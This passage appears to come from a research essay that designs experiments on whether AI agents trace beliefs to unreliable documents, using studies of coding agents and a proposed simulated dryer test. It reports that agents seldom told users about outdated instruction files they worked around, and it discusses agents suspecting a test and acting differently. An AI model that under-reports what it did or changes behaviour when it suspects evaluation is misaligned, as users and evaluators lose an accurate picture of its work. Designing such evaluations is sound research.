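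The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would answer. The model sees an old question with its previous answer hidden, learns that the answer was wrong and has to give a different one. In a neutral version, the prompt instead tells it that the answer was lost in transmission. The score compares how often the answer changes:

score = (changes after "wrong" − changes after "lost") / (100% − changes after "lost")

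If a model changes 55% of its answers in the first version and 25% in the second (invented numbers), it scores (55 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 40%. Some models could have raised their scores by answering more randomly. Only three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, had results on both sets of questions that none of the simpler strategies explained. All the models Ackerman tested are now old.

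### A checking game for sources

The same idea can test knowledge of sources, although nobody has yet run such a game. A model answers 20 questions, ten from supplied documents and ten from what it learned in training. The researcher gives each fact a single source, as Brink and colleagues did. The researcher then removes the documents and tells the model that they were unreliable. The model may check ten of its answers and loses a point for every wrong answer it keeps.

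After a warning about the documents, a model that knows its sources should use its checks on the answers that came from them. Suppose it checks eight of those answers and two others, a difference of 60 percentage points. It might have checked much the same answers without the warning because it was unsure of them. A second version of the test therefore replaces the warning with a neutral notice that the model may check ten answers. If it then checks six answers from the documents and four others, a difference of 20 points, the warning accounts for the other 40 points.

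An observer with the same record also plays the game, and the researcher subtracts the observer's score from the model's. The model could still do well by checking whatever seems unfamiliar, which is not quite the same as remembering a document. The game also doesn't test whether the model would change a failing plan.

### Agents that meet an outdated document

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a joint test. Coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, and these files often become outdated as the code changes. The researchers took three outdated lines from real projects, such as a test command that named a folder the maintainers had since moved. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed.

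With the outdated line in place, agents used the old path in 133 of 244 runs. They recovered in 130 of these, but told the user about the mismatch in only 21 and never corrected the file. Agents can evidently change course without reporting the source. But nobody asked them for the source, and recovering was easy. It typically took no more than two steps, because a search of the project revealed the new location.

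Whether an agent mentioned the mismatch depended on when the agent encountered it. When bug reports named the faulty function, Sonnet usually encountered the missing test folder while checking its own repair, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the reports were vaguer, it encountered the missing folder while reproducing the bug, and it mentioned the folder in none of the 20 runs. In a joint experiment, researchers should therefore ask about the source at a fixed point.

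The study also shows why the experimenter must test whether the document caused the belief. In one project, agents used the old folder in 55 of 80 runs when the instruction file contained the outdated line, and in 20 of 80 when it didn't. In some of those 55 runs, the agent would probably have guessed the old folder anyway, so naming the instruction file as the source would not always have been correct.

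An agent can also identify a bad source and continue to obey it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the code used another. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code precedence raised the share of choices matching the code from 4.2% to 91.4% across the two agents tested. Xu and Wu argue that models learn to rank instructions above text they read through a tool. If so, an agent that keeps a bad assumption may be following instructions rather than unable to revise it. An experiment that tests both abilities should give all its documents the same authority and tell the agent that it may depart from any of them.

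### A joint experiment, step by step

The following design is new and untested. An agent must dry a batch of seed to 8% moisture in a simulated dryer with eight numbered vents, one of which lets damp air out. It reads six short documents, including a supplier's guide and a refit sheet that wrongly lists the outlet as vent 6 instead of vent 3. With vent 6 open, moisture falls to 12% and stays there, however hot or long the agent runs the dryer.

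The vent numbers and the document containing the false sentence change between runs, so the type of document does little to help the agent guess the source. The agent works in an isolated environment, as in LEAF, where Xie and colleagues kept agents from reading the task's code or the hidden cause.

Before the first attempt, the software gives the agent a shuffled list of notes with four facts from each document and two common facts that appear in none of them. It then removes the documents. Long-running agents are in a similar position after their software condenses an old conversation. Each note includes the title of its document in the labelled condition but not in the unlabelled condition.

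The experiment then runs as follows.

1. The agent makes two attempts. The dryer resets after each, and the agent keeps its record of what happened.
2. After the second failure, the researcher asks what probably caused it. The agent then names the document behind each of four notes, one of them about the vent, or answers that no document contained the fact.
3. The software saves the session and continues it as two copies. One receives a warning that the refit sheet has turned out to be unreliable. The other receives a neutral notice that the refit sheet has moved to a new folder.
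4. Each copy may make up to three more attempts.
5. Each copy then weighs out 30 kg of seed, a job that depends on other facts in the notes.

The source question comes before the warning because the warning would give away its answer. Asking about four notes avoids singling out the false one. The questions may still prompt the agent to reconsider, so another copy of the agent should run without them.

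With an open model, the researcher can delete the internal state stored for the documents and keep the state stored for the notes, which the model computed while it could still read the documents. *Context or Knowledge* found that a model can still report sources after this kind of deletion. The observer sees only the text of the same notes, so if the agent names more sources correctly, the extra information must come from the stored state. A commercial model would have to restart from the text of the notes, so without labels it could only infer the source, as the observer does.

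Source accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent names the refit sheet as the source of the vent note. Guessing among the seven possible answers would score about 14%. The main measure of strategy is whether the first attempt after the notice is structurally different. A second measure is the number of attempts until one is.

The weighing job shows what happens to other beliefs from the same document. Only the refit sheet states that the scale reads 2 kg too high, but both the sheet and the supplier's guide limit a batch to 40 kg. After the warning, a sensible agent would check the scale against a test weight and keep the 40 kg limit. Models may drop both beliefs, since *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that they often abandon a correct answer when support for it is withdrawn, even if other evidence remains.

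A fact from a different document, that an empty sack weighs 1 kg, provides a comparison:

spread of doubt = share who check or drop the scale correction − share who check or drop the sack weight

If both shares rise equally after the warning, the agent has become more cautious in general and has not traced anything to the refit sheet.

Runs without the vent sentence would show how often agents pick vent 6 anyway. Runs in which vent 6 works would show how often agents abandon a sound approach. Retries without memory would show how often a fresh copy succeeds by luck.

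### Fixing the coding in advance

The researchers should write the coding rules after a pilot on separate tasks, then publish them before the main runs. In the dryer task, an attempt counts as structurally different if it no longer relies on vent 6 being the outlet.

| What the agent does next | Code |
|---|---|
| Opens vent 6 and raises the temperature | Variation |
| Opens vent 6 and dries a smaller batch | Variation |
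| Writes that vent 6 may be wrong, then opens only vent 6 again | Variation, with the stated doubt recorded separately |
| Opens vent 2 instead | Structurally different, although it will fail |
| Opens all eight vents | Structurally different |
| Measures the airflow at each vent | Structurally different |

Software can classify most attempts from the dryer's log, as Xu and Wu did with choices in code. Two human raters should classify the rest without seeing the notes' labels, the warning or the agent's answers about sources, and a third should settle disagreements. The raters should also classify some scripted attempts for which the researchers already know the correct answer, because two raters can agree and both be wrong.

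The agent's explanations of the failure also need scoring rules. "Vent 6 may not be the outlet" is a correct diagnosis, but "Moisture is not escaping" is only partial, because an agent could believe that and still open vent 6 wider.

### Telling the failures apart

In the copies that receive the neutral notice, the answers and the next attempt distinguish several kinds of failure.

| Suspects the vent note | Names its source | Drops it in the next attempt | Likely reading |
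|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Failure to diagnose |
| Yes | No | Yes | Failure to trace, which did not prevent recovery |
| Yes | Yes | No | Failure to act |
| No | No | Yes | A change of approach by exploration |

A single run can fit one of these patterns by chance. Comparing the four conditions gives better evidence, because the experimenter controls the labels and the warning. Suppose the following shares of agents try a structurally different approach (the numbers are invented).

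| | Neutral notice | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled notes | 40% | 80% |
| Unlabelled notes | 40% | 50% |

The warning adds 40 points with labels and 10 without them, a difference of 30 points. This result would be the clearest sign that being unable to trace sources keeps agents from changing strategy, because the warning helps agents much more when their notes show which beliefs to doubt.

If the warning helped agents as much without labels as with them, the unlabeled agents might have traced the note unaided or begun to doubt everything. Measuring how accurately they identified sources and how many of their other beliefs they doubted would distinguish the two explanations. If labels raised source accuracy but neither group changed approach until the warning came, the agents would have failed to diagnose the problem on their own.

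If the warning helps neither group, another copy of the agent should be told directly that vent 6 is not the outlet. If that copy succeeds, the problem was connecting the warning to the plan; if it still fails, it may be unable to find or carry out an alternative. Based on results from LEAF, the most likely outcome for strong models is a failure to diagnose the problem. Those models did better when told the hidden cause, but a warning about a document is a weaker hint, so it could help much less.

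### How many runs it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed per condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates to tell apart, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen risk and chance. For 50% and 60%:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

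A slightly more conservative formula gives 388, so about 390 runs per condition is a sensible target. The four conditions need 390 sessions with labels and 390 without. Continuing each session as two copies gives 1,560 continuations.

The effect of labels on the warning takes more runs to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 780 runs per condition, while detecting the 30-point effect in the invented example would take only about 80. Comparing the agent with its observer takes fewer runs because both answer questions about the same ones. If they scored 60% and 50%, and exactly one of them was right on 30% of runs, about 230 runs would be enough to detect the difference.

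These figures count only usable runs. Some agents will ignore the vent note or solve the task before the second failure. If 70% reach the source question, the researchers need about 560 runs to obtain 390 usable ones. They should report the percentage that reach the question in each label condition, because labels could affect which agents do.

The formula also treats runs as independent, but runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. If those outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, an experiment with three runs of each task could need 1.4 times as many runs per condition, or about 550. With 30 runs of each task, it could need 6.8 times as many, or about 2,650. Running every task in every condition reduces this problem, but 130 different traps with three runs each would still be much better than 13 traps with 30 runs each.

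A tie between the agent and the observer would not show that the agent has no advantage, so the joint experiment would need to report the largest advantage the data still allow, as Ferrara did. If the two models scored equally over 390 runs, and exactly one of them was right on 30% of those runs, the experiment could rule out an advantage of more than about 5 points. A version with labelled notes would also check that the agent understood the source question, since an agent that did should nearly always be right.

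### Suspicion and prior knowledge

An agent that suspects a test may search for planted errors and so seem better at tracing sources and switching strategies than it would be in ordinary use. Asking the agent where a belief came from could itself raise suspicion. The test would look more natural if the researcher instead asked which documents need correcting, as a maintainer might, and if most tasks in the series contained no planted error.

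A judge who doesn't know which condition each run belongs to can mark the runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. The main analysis should keep those runs, because the warning may have caused the suspicion, and removing them would make the conditions less comparable. A second analysis without them would show whether the results depend on them. Neither analysis can account for suspicion that the agent doesn't write down.

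Real documents look less staged. The outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues used had survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits of their files. But those projects are public, so a model's belief about the old folder names may come from its training instead of the instruction file.

Invented equipment is better for measuring source accuracy, because no model can have learned from training which vent a fictional dryer uses. Researchers can confirm this by asking the model without giving it the documents. If it names vent 6 more often than one time in eight, they should change the number. Outdated lines from real projects are better for measuring whether agents change course in ordinary work.
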